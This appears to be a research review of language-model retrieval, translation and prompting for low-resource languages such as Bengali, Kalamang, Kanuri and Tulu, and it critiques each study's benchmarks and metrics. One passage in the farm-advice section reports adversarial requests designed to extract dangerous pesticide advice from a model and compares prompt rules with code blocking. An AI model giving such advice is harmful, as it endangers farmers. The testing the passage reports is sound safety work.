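A Bengali benchmark shows how much wording can matter. In August 2026 Reza, Maria and Nimi (2026), in *Where Does Retrieval Fail?*, divided 284 official farming publications from Bangladesh into 2,882 passages and tested several retrievers on 900 questions:

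- 300 in everyday language, adapted from farmers' questions.
- 200 on safety matters such as pesticide doses, worded formally with exact product names.
- 400 built from a knowledge graph of the publications, also worded formally.

BM25 matched whole words and pairs of letters. Google's Gemini embedding model and BGE-M3 each made one embedding per passage, and a ColBERT version of BGE-M3 made one per token. A hybrid scored each passage by summing 1/(60 + rank) over the BM25 and Gemini rankings. The table gives Hit@10.

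| Retriever | Everyday | Safety | Knowledge graph | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 52.3% | 53.9% | 47.8% | 50.6% |
| Gemini embeddings | 9.3% | 97.0% | 48.9% | 46.4% |
| ColBERT with BGE-M3 | 21.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% | 48.7% |

The overall scores are close, with the hybrid slightly ahead at 53.9%. But a developer who chose Gemini's embeddings after testing them on formal questions would get a system that misses the right passage for nine out of ten everyday questions.

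Reza and colleagues attribute this to vocabulary. For example, a farmer writes that chickpea leaves are turning yellow and drooping, while the passage with the remedy is about "wilt disease". Of the crops, diseases and chemicals named in the right passages, only 3.5% appeared word for word in the farmers' questions. This explanation is incomplete, because a vocabulary gap should hurt keyword search at least as much, but BM25, a keyword method, did equally well on everyday and safety questions. BM25 may have found the right passages from shared crop names alone, and matching pairs of letters would have helped it with words that differ only in their endings.

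The scores may be too low because only one passage counted as right for each question, so another passage with equally good advice was a miss. They may also be too high because the researchers dropped 100 everyday questions when the annotators could not agree on the right passage, and some of those were probably the vaguest.

They also translated the questions and passages into English.

| Questions | Passages | BM25 | Gemini embeddings |
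|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | Bengali | 50.6% | 46.4% |
| English | Bengali | 0.4% | 42.5% |
| English | English | 38.4% | 44.2% |

BM25 failed on English questions about Bengali passages, as keyword search usually does across languages. Gemini's embeddings lost only four points, perhaps because every passage was in Bengali, whereas the UAE study ranked passages in two languages in one list. Translating everything into English doubled the Hit@5 of OpenAI's model in the Kinyarwanda test but did not help here. Translation seems to help only when the embedding model handles the original language badly.

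Settings mattered as much as the choice of retriever. Gemini's embedding service lets developers specify whether a text is a question or a document. When Reza and colleagues instead used a general setting for comparing sentences, Hit@10 fell from 46.4% to 6.3%, a result that might lead a developer to wrongly conclude that the model cannot search Bengali. A limit of 128 tokens per passage, a common default, cut off part of nearly every Bengali passage and reduced ColBERT's score from 48.7% to 37.6%.

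### Services for farmers

Many farm-advice services avoid search in the local language. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes five services built for farmers in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. In the usual design, software transcribes the caller's speech and translates it into English. A language model then answers from English documents, and the software translates the reply back and reads it aloud.

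Errors early in this chain send the search in the wrong direction. In Hindi, the speech software could mistake a local pronunciation of "mushroom" for a similar-sounding word meaning "mosquitoes", so the system searched for mosquitoes. Translation programs sometimes translated a spelling of *dhaan*, the word for rice in the field, as "money". For Gikuyu, a Kenyan language, one team recorded hundreds of farmers and built the best speech recogniser then available, but the results became much worse when the team fed the recogniser's text to a translator. Writers and programs mark Gikuyu vowels differently, and a different mark could substantially change the translation.

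Collis and colleagues also had agronomists rate several models' answers to English questions from a set of 114 questions and answers that agronomists had helped to write. The ratings were very high and did not differ significantly between models. This suggests that general farming knowledge was not the main weakness. However, the test left out the speech and translation steps, and it could not capture much of the local detail that the right answer often depends on, such as a plot's previous crop or the fertiliser already on it.

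A survey of more than 800 users measured their satisfaction but not whether the advice was correct. The services had a net promoter score of 60, compared with an average of 46 for digital farm services worldwide. The score is the percentage of users very likely to recommend a service minus the percentage unlikely to. About a third of the farmers found the information hard to understand, even though 30% of those surveyed had some higher education. Among those who had not acted on the advice, half said they could not get or afford what they needed.

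Researchers from the Bengali benchmark also built an advice system, described in *KrishokTech* (Reza, Maria and colleagues, 2026). The system surrounds the language model with checks run by ordinary code. If a farmer asks which pesticide to spray without naming a crop, the system asks for the crop before it searches. The code caught all 30 such requests in a set of 200 real questions.

Without a crop filter, 36.5% of 400 deliberately difficult questions returned at least one passage in the top five that was only about a different crop. Adding the right crop to the search reduced this to 30.3%, and a filter that removed passages on other crops reduced it to zero. But the filter and the test used the same list of crop names. When the researchers inspected 30 of the filtered results by title, four still mentioned plants missing from the list, such as carrots.

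Another check compares every dose in the model's draft with the retrieved passage and the official range, and deletes any sentence that fails. The researchers inserted 118 wrong doses into 38 sound answers, and the check removed 114 of them without rejecting any of the original answers. A model's own mistakes may be harder to detect than inserted ones.

Reza and colleagues also compared these checks with instructions in the prompt. Of 280 requests designed to obtain dangerous advice, 147 succeeded with a neutral prompt. Adding safety rules to the prompt reduced that number to 30, and code that blocks high-risk requests before they reach the model would have stopped 17 of those. They tested each part separately and did not measure whether farmers received better advice overall.

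### From better search to better answers

KinyaColBERT and the Bengali benchmark tested only the retrieval of passages. Neither had a language model write answers from them, so neither shows that a better retriever leads to better advice. It very likely helps, since a model cannot use a passage it never receives. But in the UAE system, the model gave wrong answers to about a fifth of the questions for which it had the right passage. The error rate could well be higher in Kinyarwanda, which a model may read and write badly.

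The closest test of this link in farming, *Agri-Query* (2025), used English. Models answered questions about a 59,000-token agricultural manual. Combining keyword and embedding search consistently gave more accurate answers than other kinds of search, and much more accurate answers than putting the whole manual in the prompt. With the combined search, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 88% of the time and the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B 86%. Even so, Gemini answered about a fifth of the questions whose answers were not in the manual.

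*Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (Singh, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Digital Green, the organisation behind one of the five services, used facts checked by farming experts to fine-tune GPT-4o Mini instead of adding retrieval. On questions from Bihar, the share of the experts' facts that appeared in the answers rose from 26.2% to 50.3%, and F1 rose from 37.2% to 51.8%. If that F1 comes from the average precision and recall, precision fell from about 64% to 53%, so the model stated more of the right facts but also more claims that were not on the experts' list. Singh and colleagues leave a direct comparison with retrieval for later work.

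Two trials under way should show whether such services help farmers. The AEA RCT Registry's *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* describes a randomised trial of Digital Green's chatbot in 600 Kenyan villages, due to end in March 2027. A trial in 317 Ethiopian villages, registered as *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia*, runs until January 2028. Both evaluate a whole service, so they are unlikely to show how much the search contributes.

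## Kalamang: translating from a grammar book placed in the prompt

Search models found the wrong Kinyarwanda passages partly because they were trained on little Kinyarwanda. About 130 people speak Kalamang, most of them on the largest of the Karas Islands, off the coast of West Papua in Indonesia, and language models have been trained on almost none of it. A prompt for translating Kalamang therefore has to supply its words, endings and word order.

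The linguist Eline Visser published a Kalamang dictionary in 2020 and a grammar of more than 500 pages in 2022. Many other languages with hardly any web text also have a long grammar. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of 1,904 languages with a grammar of at least 300 pages. If a model could translate from a grammar in its prompt, many of these languages could have machine translation without anyone collecting training data.

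Kalamang is well suited to testing this idea. According to Sebastian Ruder's newsletter *true zero shot mt*, it has no close relative with many speakers, it uses the Latin alphabet, and the community gave permission for the research.

### The original experiment

In 2023 Garrett Tanzer, Visser and three colleagues released a test called Machine Translation from One Book. The model is given teaching material and then translates 50 sentences in each direction between Kalamang and English. The material consists of the grammar, a word list and 375 Kalamang sentences with English translations, according to *Cartridges* (2025). The whole book was too long for many models, so the team also prepared extracts of about 50,000 and 100,000 tokens.

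The team scored translations with chrF, which counts the character sequences that a translation shares with a reference translation. Later studies mostly use chrF++, which also counts shared words and pairs of words. For every length from one to six characters, software calculates precision (the share of the translation's sequences that occur in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's sequences that occur in the translation). With P and R as the averages over all lengths, including the words,

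chrF++ = 100 × 5PR / (4P + R)

The formula gives recall more weight than precision. Suppose the reference is just "fish" and the model writes "dish". The two words share three of four letters, two of three letter pairs and one of two three-letter sequences, but not the whole word, so this wrong translation scores about 38 out of 100.

Good translations can also score badly. Pei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages*, give an example from Manchu, an endangered language of north-east China. A model's translation, "From this point forward, wild animals are abundant", scored 24 on chrF against the reference "From there onwards beasts were plentiful". The scores are therefore more useful for comparing prompts than for judging whether a translation is fit to use. *Speaking of Language* (2026) describes chrF++ scores between 25 and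 55 as "almost usable", which is generous at the lower end.

Shaw and colleagues report the main results for translation into Kalamang. Tanzer's team got a chrF of 45.8 from the best model, against 57.0 for a person who had learned from the same materials. In 2024 Google put the whole book into the prompt of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in a million tokens, and reported a chrF of 59.1. Slator's *Google AI Chief Touts Ultra Low Resource Machine Translation* quotes Google's conclusion that the model translates "at a similar level to a person learning from the same content".

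That person did not speak Kalamang, so the comparison is with a beginner using a book. The test also had too few sentences for a 2-point gap to show which of the two was better. Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, publicised a human rating of 4.36 out of 6 for Gemini, according to Computer Weekly. But the raters included the beginner, who scored Gemini's translations alongside his or her own. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* that this could bias the result.

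### Examples against explanations

A grammar book contains both explanations and translated examples. In one passage, Visser explains that the ending *-et* turns *leng* ("village") into *lenget* ("villager"), and that *-at* marks the object of a sentence. She then gives the example *ma sontum lengetat merengguen*, with a gloss (a line that labels each part of each word) and the translation "He gathered the village people."

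Aycock and colleagues separated the two kinds of text and put each into the prompt of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper model than the one in Google's report, to see which helped. They combined the original test sentences into one set of 100. They also tried a short prompt with five of the book's examples for each word of the sentence, chosen for the most similar spelling. The table gives chrF++ scores, with prompt lengths in words and punctuation marks.

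| Material in the prompt | Length | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English | Needed Kalamang words present in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 | 0% |
| Explanations only | 81,270 | 22.6 | 27.5 | 35% |
| Examples only | 18,309 | 30.8 | 34.7 | 41% |
| Whole book | 99,579 | 34.4 | 34.4 | 46% |
| Word list | 9,011 | 29.1 | 27.9 | 54% |
| A few retrieved examples | 852 | 38.9 | 33.4 | 46% |

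(The last column is for translation into Kalamang.)

Translation into English was as good with the examples alone as with the whole book. Translation into Kalamang was 3.6 points better with the whole book than with the examples alone, but a few retrieved examples, totalling less than 1% of the book's length, beat the whole book by 4.5 points.

The explanations doubled the score compared with supplying no material. But they also give the meanings of Kalamang words, such as *leng* and *lenget*, so the gain may come from vocabulary. Aycock and colleagues support this with a statistical model in which the share of needed words found in the prompt accounts for 84% of the variation in scores for translation into Kalamang and 87% into English. They conclude that the explanations add nothing significant beyond the extra words.

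Vocabulary cannot fully explain the scores, though. A prompt listing all the book's examples as plain sentence pairs contained exactly as many of the needed words as the short retrieved prompt, but scored 26.6 instead of 38.9. A few relevant examples were much better than 1,239 mostly irrelevant ones. Adding glosses to the same list raised the score to 33.7, within a point of the whole book. Because layout alone can change the score this much, it is hard to credit the whole book's 3.6-point advantage over the examples to grammar.

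The grammar book's explanations still made little difference when the prompts also included a word list and 400 more sentence pairs. The prompt with the whole book scored 43.7 into Kalamang and 46.1 into English, while the prompt with only examples and words scored 40.7 and 46.6.

Individual translations show that a model with these scores is still far from reliable. One test sentence, *Ma kaleuna ning*, means "He has a kidney-disease." With the examples, Gemini wrote "He is sick." With the whole book, it wrote "He/She is not sick." An English speaker who knew no Kalamang could not tell which translation was more accurate.

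The test used only 100 short, easy sentences, and the researchers cite work suggesting that chrF has to differ by about 3 points before more than 90% of people would agree that one system is better. They scored translations automatically because they could not recruit proficient Kalamang speakers, so nobody checked the model's Kalamang. The main results also come from one model. The whole book was too long for Llama-3.1-8B, the other model compared, which scored only 9.7 when translating into Kalamang, even with the examples.

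### Nepali and Guarani

Aycock and colleagues repeated the test on Nepali and on Guarani, a language of Paraguay, with a grammar book for each and 1,012 test sentences. Gemini already had some ability in both languages. In these tests, the retrieved examples came from a separate collection of translated sentences rather than from the books.

| Material in the prompt | English to Nepali | Nepali to English | English to Guarani | Guarani to English |
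|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.5 | 65.2 | 26.6 | 41.3 |
| Explanations only | 41.8 | 64.5 | 19.3 | 34.5 |
| Examples only | 42.5 | 64.9 | 25.8 | 41.8 |
| Whole book | 42.6 | 64.4 | 22.2 | 38.7 |
| A few retrieved examples | 43.2 | 64.9 | 29.2 | 43.1 |

Nothing made much difference for Nepali. For Guarani, the whole book lowered the scores by 3 to 4 points, and the explanations alone lowered them by about 7. As with GPT-5.4 and medical passages, extra text made results worse when the model could already do much of the task.

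### Judging sentences and labelling word parts

A grammar might be more useful for tasks that are directly about grammar. Aycock and colleagues tested Gemini on two such tasks in Kalamang. In the first, it had to tell an original sentence from a copy with its words reordered. In the second, it had to gloss a sentence, labelling each part of each word with its meaning or function.

They also replaced the book's explanations with entries from Grambank, a database that records the features of languages in a standard form. One entry records that English has definite articles and Kalamang does not. These entries and the book's examples together gave the best results on both tasks. On the first, the combination beat the examples alone by up to 3 percentage points and the whole book by up to 8.

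| Material in the prompt | Word parts labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| Explanations only | 21.0% |
| Whole book | 40.1% |
| Examples only | 45.4% |
| Grambank entries and examples | 46.1% |

The best result also beat five systems that researchers had built or trained for this kind of labelling. But most of the gain came from the examples, and the last 0.7 points may be chance, since the test had only 447 words. Adding Visser's explanations to the examples lowered the score, so grammatical information helped only slightly, and only in the form of the database entries.

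### A small translation model

Aycock and colleagues then trained NLLB, a translation model with 1.3 billion parameters, on the book's example sentences, which took an hour on one graphics card. Into Kalamang, NLLB scored 34.2, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book (34.4). Into English, it scored 28.6 against Gemini's 34.4. Training on 400 more sentence pairs raised NLLB's scores to 38.7 into Kalamang and 36.9 into English.

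The small model matched Gemini in only one direction when Gemini had the book in its prompt. For translation into Kalamang, the small model needed the extra sentences to score about the same as Gemini with a few retrieved examples (38.7 against 38.9). The small model is cheaper to use because a community could run it on its own computer, whereas Gemini has to process the whole book again for every request unless the provider stores it between requests.

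### Stronger models and other languages

Later studies support the conclusion that examples help translation much more than explanations do. In 2025 Shaw and colleagues repeated the Kalamang test with GPT-4.1, a much stronger model than Gemini 1.5 Flash. Its chrF++ was 16.1 with no material, 40.5 with the grammar, 54.2 with example sentences and 55.1 with both. Each of the last three figures has a standard error of about 3 points, so adding the grammar to the examples made no measurable difference.

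The same researchers also tested Kanuri, which has about 9.7 million speakers around Lake Chad but little digital text. They scanned a 373-page grammar, corrected it by hand and extracted 2,001 example sentences. Kanuri speakers translated new English sentences, some built around dictionary words and others about health and humanitarian aid.

In addition to using chrF++, Shaw and colleagues had people compare each translation with one by a Kanuri speaker. Other Kanuri speakers chose the more natural of the two. To compare meaning, Kanuri speakers translated both versions back into English, and an English speaker chose the one closer to the original sentence. A score of 100% means that people chose the two equally often. The table covers the sentences built from dictionary words. All the people and models also had the dictionary.

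| Translator and material | chrF++ | Naturalness | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with the whole grammar | 13.7 | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 with example sentences | 15.0 | 15% | 29% |
| Linguist with the whole grammar | 16.0 | 12% | 27% |

Even the 29% means that the judge preferred GPT-4.1's version in only about one pair in seven. One English sentence advised staying away from people who shout in public places. After GPT-4.1 translated it and the result was translated back, it advised keeping informed anyone who "constantly investigates where meetings are being held". The back-translation may have introduced some of the errors, but the speaker's version of the same sentence kept its meaning when translated back.

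The linguist, who had no significant knowledge of Kanuri, did about as well as GPT-4.1. A grammar book and a dictionary may not contain enough for anyone to translate realistic sentences well. On the aid sentences, GPT-4.1 scored 35% for meaning with either the grammar or the examples, perhaps because the prompt included a glossary with whole phrases from that field.

The test sentences probably explain much of the difference between 55 on Kalamang and less than 20 on Kanuri. The Kalamang sentences come from Visser's own dictionary material, so they resemble the examples in her grammar. The Kanuri sentences are longer and deal with subjects such as outbreaks and research data. GPT-4.1 scored 31.6 on simple sentences from a Kanuri language course when given the example sentences. A high score on the Kalamang test may therefore be a poor guide to how well a model would translate a speaker's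 own messages or a health leaflet.

Newer models still have not learned Kalamang. *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (Ravikumar, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 scored 12.0 from Kalamang into English with no supplied material. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 11.3 without material and 27.8 with sections of the grammar. The study used a different test set of 500 sentences, so its scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. The sections could also contain example sentences, so the gain does not show that the grammatical explanations helped.

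Ravikumar and colleagues got much smaller gains for two other languages. Grammar sections raised the score by 1.2 points for Tuatschin, a Romansh dialect in Switzerland, and by 0.8 for Mandan, a Native American language in which a single verb can express what takes a whole sentence in English. Mandan's starting score was as low as Kalamang's, so a grammar book does not necessarily help much, even when a model knows little of the language.

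Several studies varied the dictionary, the examples and the grammar separately:

- In 2024 Hus and Anastasopoulos tested GPT-4 Turbo on 16 languages for *Back to School* (2024). According to Shaw and colleagues, it did better with a dictionary and example sentences than with the full grammar in all but three cases.
- Pei and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 337 Manchu sentences. Its chrF was 21.9 with no material, 32.7 with detailed dictionary entries and 33.7 with ten similar examples as well. Adding grammar passages, which they had picked to fit each sentence, left it between 33.1 and 33.8.
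- Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, trained a small Qwen model to use such material on other languages and then tested it on Kalamang.

Pei and colleagues also checked whether the models were relying on Manchu they had learned in training. They replaced every letter in the Manchu text with another, so that *amban* became *encep*, and made the same change in the dictionary and examples. Most models scored only slightly lower, so they were mainly using the prompt.

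Šnajdr and colleagues trained the model on languages such as Romansh, but not Kalamang, rewarding it more the closer its translation came to the reference. For each test sentence, the prompt contained two dictionary entries per word, a few similar examples and two grammar passages. They trained a separate copy of the model for each row below, leaving out the same material in training and testing. Scores are chrF.

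| Material in the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary, examples and grammar | 34.6 | 38.4 |
| No grammar | 33.2 | 38.2 |
| No examples | 27.3 | 29.3 |
| No dictionary | 26.3 | 31.5 |
| Nothing | 17.0 | 19.7 |

Removing the grammar lowered the score by 1.4 points in one direction and 0.2 in the other, while removing either the dictionary or the examples lowered it by roughly 7 to 9. Before this training, the same model scored 25.6 when translating into Kalamang with all three kinds of material. Training in the use of a dictionary and examples therefore carried over to a language the model had never seen, although the result is still poor.

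### Can models apply grammar rules at all?

Language models can sometimes use a grammar. In *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026) invented pairs of languages that no model could have seen. Each prompt contained a complete list of paired rules and words but no translated sentences. In their English and Japanese illustration, one rule puts the verb before the object in English and after it in Japanese, and others pair "the box" with *hako wo* and "open" with *akemasu*.

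GPT-5 translated almost perfectly when the grammar was tiny and the sentences were short. Accuracy fell sharply as the grammar grew towards the several thousand rules that Petty and colleagues estimate a human language needs, and it also fell on sentences longer than about 20 words. Word order did not matter much. Verb endings that change with the subject made translation harder, as did less common scripts. Hebrew letters and vowel marks were the worst. Typical errors were choosing the wrong word from the list, inventing one, or leaving a word untranslated.

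Petty and colleagues present this as evidence against Aycock's conclusion. It shows that GPT-5 can follow explicit rules without examples, but the rules they used are far easier to use than Visser's book. Those rules cover every sentence in the test and leave nothing to interpretation, whereas linguists write grammars for other linguists, and the reader has to work out which paragraph applies. The results do agree with Aycock's in one respect, since GPT-5 broke down when given a full-sized grammar. Because each sentence had a known correct translation, the researchers could also check for exact matches, and found that chrF++ considerably overstated the models' accuracy.

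Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Read it in Two Steps*, split a grammar of Zhuang, a language of southern China, into separate rules. The models' main difficulty was finding the right rule. When given the right rules, they could apply simple ones but struggled with complicated ones. Writing the rules as computer code improved both finding and applying them, and raised BLEU, the score based on shared word sequences, by 13.1%.

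Pei, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed the search in *Reasoning over Grammar*. They used two languages for which linguists had already marked the grammatical structure of each test sentence: Chintang, from Nepal, and Xibe, a close relative of Manchu. One prompt listed the relevant dictionary entries and rules. The other arranged the rules into a step-by-step analysis of the sentence, combining words into phrases and leaving blanks for the model to fill in with their meanings. Another model then rated the translations from 0 to 100.

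With the step-by-step analysis, the rating of the largest model, Gemma 4 31B, rose from 43 to 65 for Chintang and from 60 to 63 for Xibe. Pei and colleagues regard the two prompts as containing the same linguistic information, but the one with the analysis also spells out how the words in the sentence depend on each other, which is a large part of understanding it.

The researchers then trained smaller models to write the analysis themselves. The models quickly learned the format but often got the sentence structure or the meaning of a word wrong. For Chintang, Qwen3-8B's rating was 24 when it was given the list of rules, 46 when it was given the ready-made analysis and 26 after it was trained to produce its own. Using grammar this way therefore requires a linguist to analyse every new sentence, or accurate software to do it instead, and many low-resource languages have neither.

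## Tulu: a long structured prompt in place of training data

A model given a Kalamang grammar has no closely related language to fall back on, but a model asked for Tulu tends to answer in Kannada, a related language with far more text online. About 2.5 million people speak Tulu, most of them around the city of Mangaluru on India's south-western coast. Kannada belongs to the same branch of the Dravidian family and has about 44 million speakers. Narayanan and Aepli (2024), in *A Tulu Resource for Machine Translation*, explain that schools and offices in the region use Kannada or Malayalam, and that Tulu speakers write their language in the Kannada script and use more and more Kannada words.

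Software also mistakes Tulu input for Kannada. In September 2023 Google Translate did not offer Tulu, and when Narayanan and Aepli gave it Tulu sentences, it treated them as Kannada. Its English translations scored 7 on BLEU, against 26 for a system the two researchers had built. They had trained their own system on Kannada first, and it made similar mistakes. It translated *uppuna* ("together") as "salt", because *uppu* is the Kannada word for salt.

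Demand for Tulu text may grow. In September 2026 the state of Karnataka made Tulu an additional administrative language in two coastal districts, according to IANS's *Karnataka cabinet gives Tulu official language status* (2026).

Devadiga and Chopra (2026), in *Making Large Language Models Speak Tulu*, tried to get general-purpose models to hold a simple conversation in Tulu without fine-tuning. They put everything the models needed into one structured prompt of about 2,800 tokens.

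### The five parts of the prompt

| Part | Tokens | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 50 | The model's role and task |
| Forbidden words | 400 | 50 Kannada words, each with the Tulu word to use instead |
| Grammar | 800 | Tables of pronouns, verb forms and case endings, and the rule that the verb comes last |
| Examples | 1,200 | Ten questions with answers in Tulu |
| Self-check | 350 | Six checks, such as whether the answer avoids the forbidden words, and steps for composing it |

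The prompt and the answers use Latin letters with a fixed spelling. This cut the average length of a Tulu word from 3.2 tokens to 1.4, and contamination with Kannada fell most where the number of tokens fell most. Devadiga and Chopra acknowledge that speakers may prefer the Kannada script or the older Tigalari script, so a real service would need to ask them.

The researchers wrote 200 example questions and answers by hand and had three native speakers check them. They then had a model generate 500 more in conversation with itself, and kept 320 after three copies of a model graded them for grammar, vocabulary, naturalness and sense. Ten checked examples in the prompt worked better than 20 of the generated ones by 3 to 4 percentage points, so the generated material seems to have added little to the prompt itself.

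### Results for three models

The researchers tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B on 100 questions they had not used to develop the prompt. They compared the full prompt with a short request to answer in Tulu. None of these models is current, and newer ones may perform differently with the short request alone.

| Measure | Short request | Full prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical accuracy | 15–25% | 78–85% |
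| Kannada contamination | 75–82% | 5–7% |

Each range covers the three models. The contamination score is based on a list of 50 common Kannada words, and a lower score means fewer of them appeared in the answers.

Devadiga and Chopra also report how the scores changed as they built up the prompt. The last row matches Gemini's results.

| Version of the prompt | Tokens | Contamination | Grammatical accuracy |
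|---|---|---|---|
| Short request | 150 | 80% | 18% |
| With basic grammar and 30 common words | 850 | 28% | 65% |
| With 15 forbidden words as well | 1,400 | 12% | 67% |
| Full prompt | 2,800 | 5% | 85% |

Most of the fall in contamination came before the prompt forbade any words. The last step raised the grammar score by 18 points, but it added fuller tables, the ten examples and the self-check together, so it is unclear which was responsible.

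Three native speakers, all university-educated and living in cities, rated 150 of the answers. Their scores for grammar and contamination fell in the same ranges as the automatic ones. They rated fluency 3.6 out of 5, and many answers sounded like translations. A quarter of the errors were in register, meaning the answer used the wrong level of formality for the situation.

The researchers estimate that about 15% of outputs contain errors and advise against using the method in education, law or health care. These errors also make it a poor fit for the government offices that may now need Tulu.

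As a reference point, they fine-tuned a small model on a limited set of Tulu data, and it reached 76% for grammar and 8% for contamination, close to the prompted models. They do not present this as a strict comparison, but it shows that a small amount of training data can also be effective. Narayanan and Aepli found the same in translation, where one of their English-to-Tulu models rose from 13 to 35 BLEU after further training on 8,300 sentences that other researchers had already published in Kannada and Tulu.

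### Forbidding a word by name

Devadiga and Chopra call the instructions about forbidden words negative constraints. A model is trained on far more Kannada than Tulu, so it is much more likely to write the Kannada *naanu* for "I" than the Tulu *yān*. Telling it to answer in Tulu shifts the odds only a little. A negative constraint, such as an instruction never to use *naanu* and always to use *yān*, names both the unwanted word and its replacement.

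Comparing successive versions of the prompt gives some evidence that the ban itself reduces contamination. The second version already gave *yān* as the word for "I" in its pronoun table, but *naanu* still appeared in the answers. Adding the ban cut contamination from 28% to 12%. Across the three models, negative constraints lowered contamination by 12 to 18 percentage points. They barely improved grammar, which went from 65% to 67%.

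Each ban also supplies a Tulu word, so the list serves as a small dictionary too. Comparing it with a plain glossary of the same pairs, without the word "never", would show how much the prohibition adds. The researchers report that capitals and words such as "CRITICAL" improved compliance by 4 to 6 points, but changing the order of the prompt's parts moved the results by 2 to 4 points, so gains of this size could be noise.

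They also tried three ways of steering Llama's choice of tokens directly instead of through instructions. These methods left contamination between 12% and 18% and grammatical accuracy between 68% and 75%. The full prompt did better on both measures. Unlike the method for keeping Llama's answers in Chinese or Arabic, it also works with chat services that give users no access to token probabilities.

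### A measure that resembles the prompt

The prompt forbids 50 Kannada words, and the contamination score is also based on 50. Both lists hold the Kannada words that most often appear in the Tulu output, so they are probably the same or nearly so. Devadiga and Chopra write that they cannot tell whether banning some Kannada words also makes the model avoid others. This also suggests that the lists match, because the contamination scores would have shown the effect on other words if the scored list had included many that were not in the prompt.

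A score of 5% may therefore show mainly that the models obeyed the ban. An answer could avoid every forbidden word and still be full of other Kannada words, endings or turns of phrase. The researchers acknowledge that their list misses these. The fall from 80% to 28% is less affected because it came before the ban, but the grammar section added at that stage also supplied Tulu equivalents of some of the forbidden words.

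It is also unclear how much Kannada a good Tulu answer should contain. The roughly 15 volunteers who translated English sentences into Tulu for Narayanan and Aepli often had to choose between an old Tulu word that few people still use and the Kannada or Sanskrit word that has replaced it. Tulu has no widely accepted standard form to settle such choices.

The grammar score has a similar weakness. The automatic checker used the same rules as the prompt, so a model that followed the prompt scored well even where the prompt was wrong. The published examples suggest this is a real risk. The table compares five of the forbidden words and their replacements with the Tulu words that other sources give.

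| Meaning | Forbidden Kannada word | Replacement in the prompt | Tulu word in other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | *naanu* | *yān* | *yaan* |
| you | *nīnu* | *Ir* | *ee* (one person), *eeru* (formal) |
| what | *yenu* | *yena* | *daane* |
| where | *yelli* | *enge* | *(v)ôlu* |
| how | *hēge* | *encha* | *encha* |

The words for "I" and "how" agree apart from spelling. For "what", *Learn Tulu Online* (2009), a phrase list for learners, has *daane*, while the prompt has *yena*, which is one letter away from the Kannada word it replaces. For "where", *The Interrogative Basis of Dravidian* (1932), a linguistics article, has *(v)ôlu*, while the prompt has *enge*, which looks like the Tamil word. Tulu dialects differ, and neither source is a modern reference grammar, so the prompt may be right for some speakers. If the prompt is wrong, a model that wrote *enge* would still have gained credit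 for avoiding a forbidden Kannada word and for following the prompt's vocabulary.

The word for "you" is a clearer problem. Kannada *nīnu* addresses one person informally, and *Sentence formation in Tulu* (2010) pairs it with *ee*. The prompt replaces *nīnu* with *Ir*, the formal word that Narayanan and Aepli spell *eeru*. A model that follows this rule will address everyone formally, which may explain some of the errors in register.

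The three raters were native speakers, but they had helped write the grammar and had already accepted its rules and word choices, so they could easily miss any such faults they had overlooked then. Speakers from other towns or social groups who had no part in the prompt would have been a better check. The researchers compared two regions and found no real difference in grammar or contamination, but both were in the coastal dialect area.

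Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words less predictable, lowered grammatical accuracy but improved fluency. At a temperature of 0.3, accuracy was 87% and fluency was 3.4 out of 5. At 1.0, accuracy was 79% and fluency was 4.2. This suggests that the checker's scores and a listener's judgement depend on different qualities.

The test was also small. The researchers ran the full prompt five times and give a 95% confidence interval of 82% to 88% for grammar, but all five runs used the same 100 questions, so the interval shows how much the score varies between runs, not how much it would vary with new questions. If each question counts once, 85 right out of 100 has a Wilson interval of about 77% to 91%, and 78 out of 100 has one of about 69% to 85%. These intervals overlap, so the three models may be equally good.

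### Adding the grammar and taking it away

Devadiga and Chopra conclude that negative constraints help all models about equally, while the value of the grammar section varies "by model architecture", from 8 to 22 points. They measured the grammar section's effect in two ways, and only one supports this conclusion.

| Test | Effect on grammatical accuracy |
|---|---|
| Add the grammar to the short request | Gain of 38 to 43 points on every model |
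| Remove the grammar from the full prompt | Loss of 25 and 24 points on Gemini and GPT-4o, and 8 on Llama |

(The build-up of the prompt implies a gain of 47 points, from 18% to 65%, and the researchers' summary gives the largest loss as 22, so the figures in the paper do not agree exactly.)

When the researchers added grammar to the short request, it was the only information about Tulu the models had, and all three gained about the same amount. When they removed grammar from the full prompt, the models still had the examples, the forbidden words with their replacements, and the self-check, which overlap with the grammar. For instance, an example answer containing *yān* and a verb with the right ending shows the model much of what is in the grammar tables.

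The ablation therefore measures only what the grammar adds beyond the other parts of the prompt. Llama may lose little without the grammar because it picks up endings well from examples, or because it makes little use of the grammar once the prompt is long. Neither would mean that Llama is bad at using grammar, and the first test suggests that it is not. Separating these explanations would require removing the grammar alone, the examples alone, and then both.

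Chance may also play a part. The losses for Llama and Gemini differ by 17 points, which on 100 questions is only about two standard errors if the runs are independent. "Architecture" is also a doubtful explanation, since the three models come from different companies and differ in training text, size and fine-tuning. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers attribute the variation to training data.

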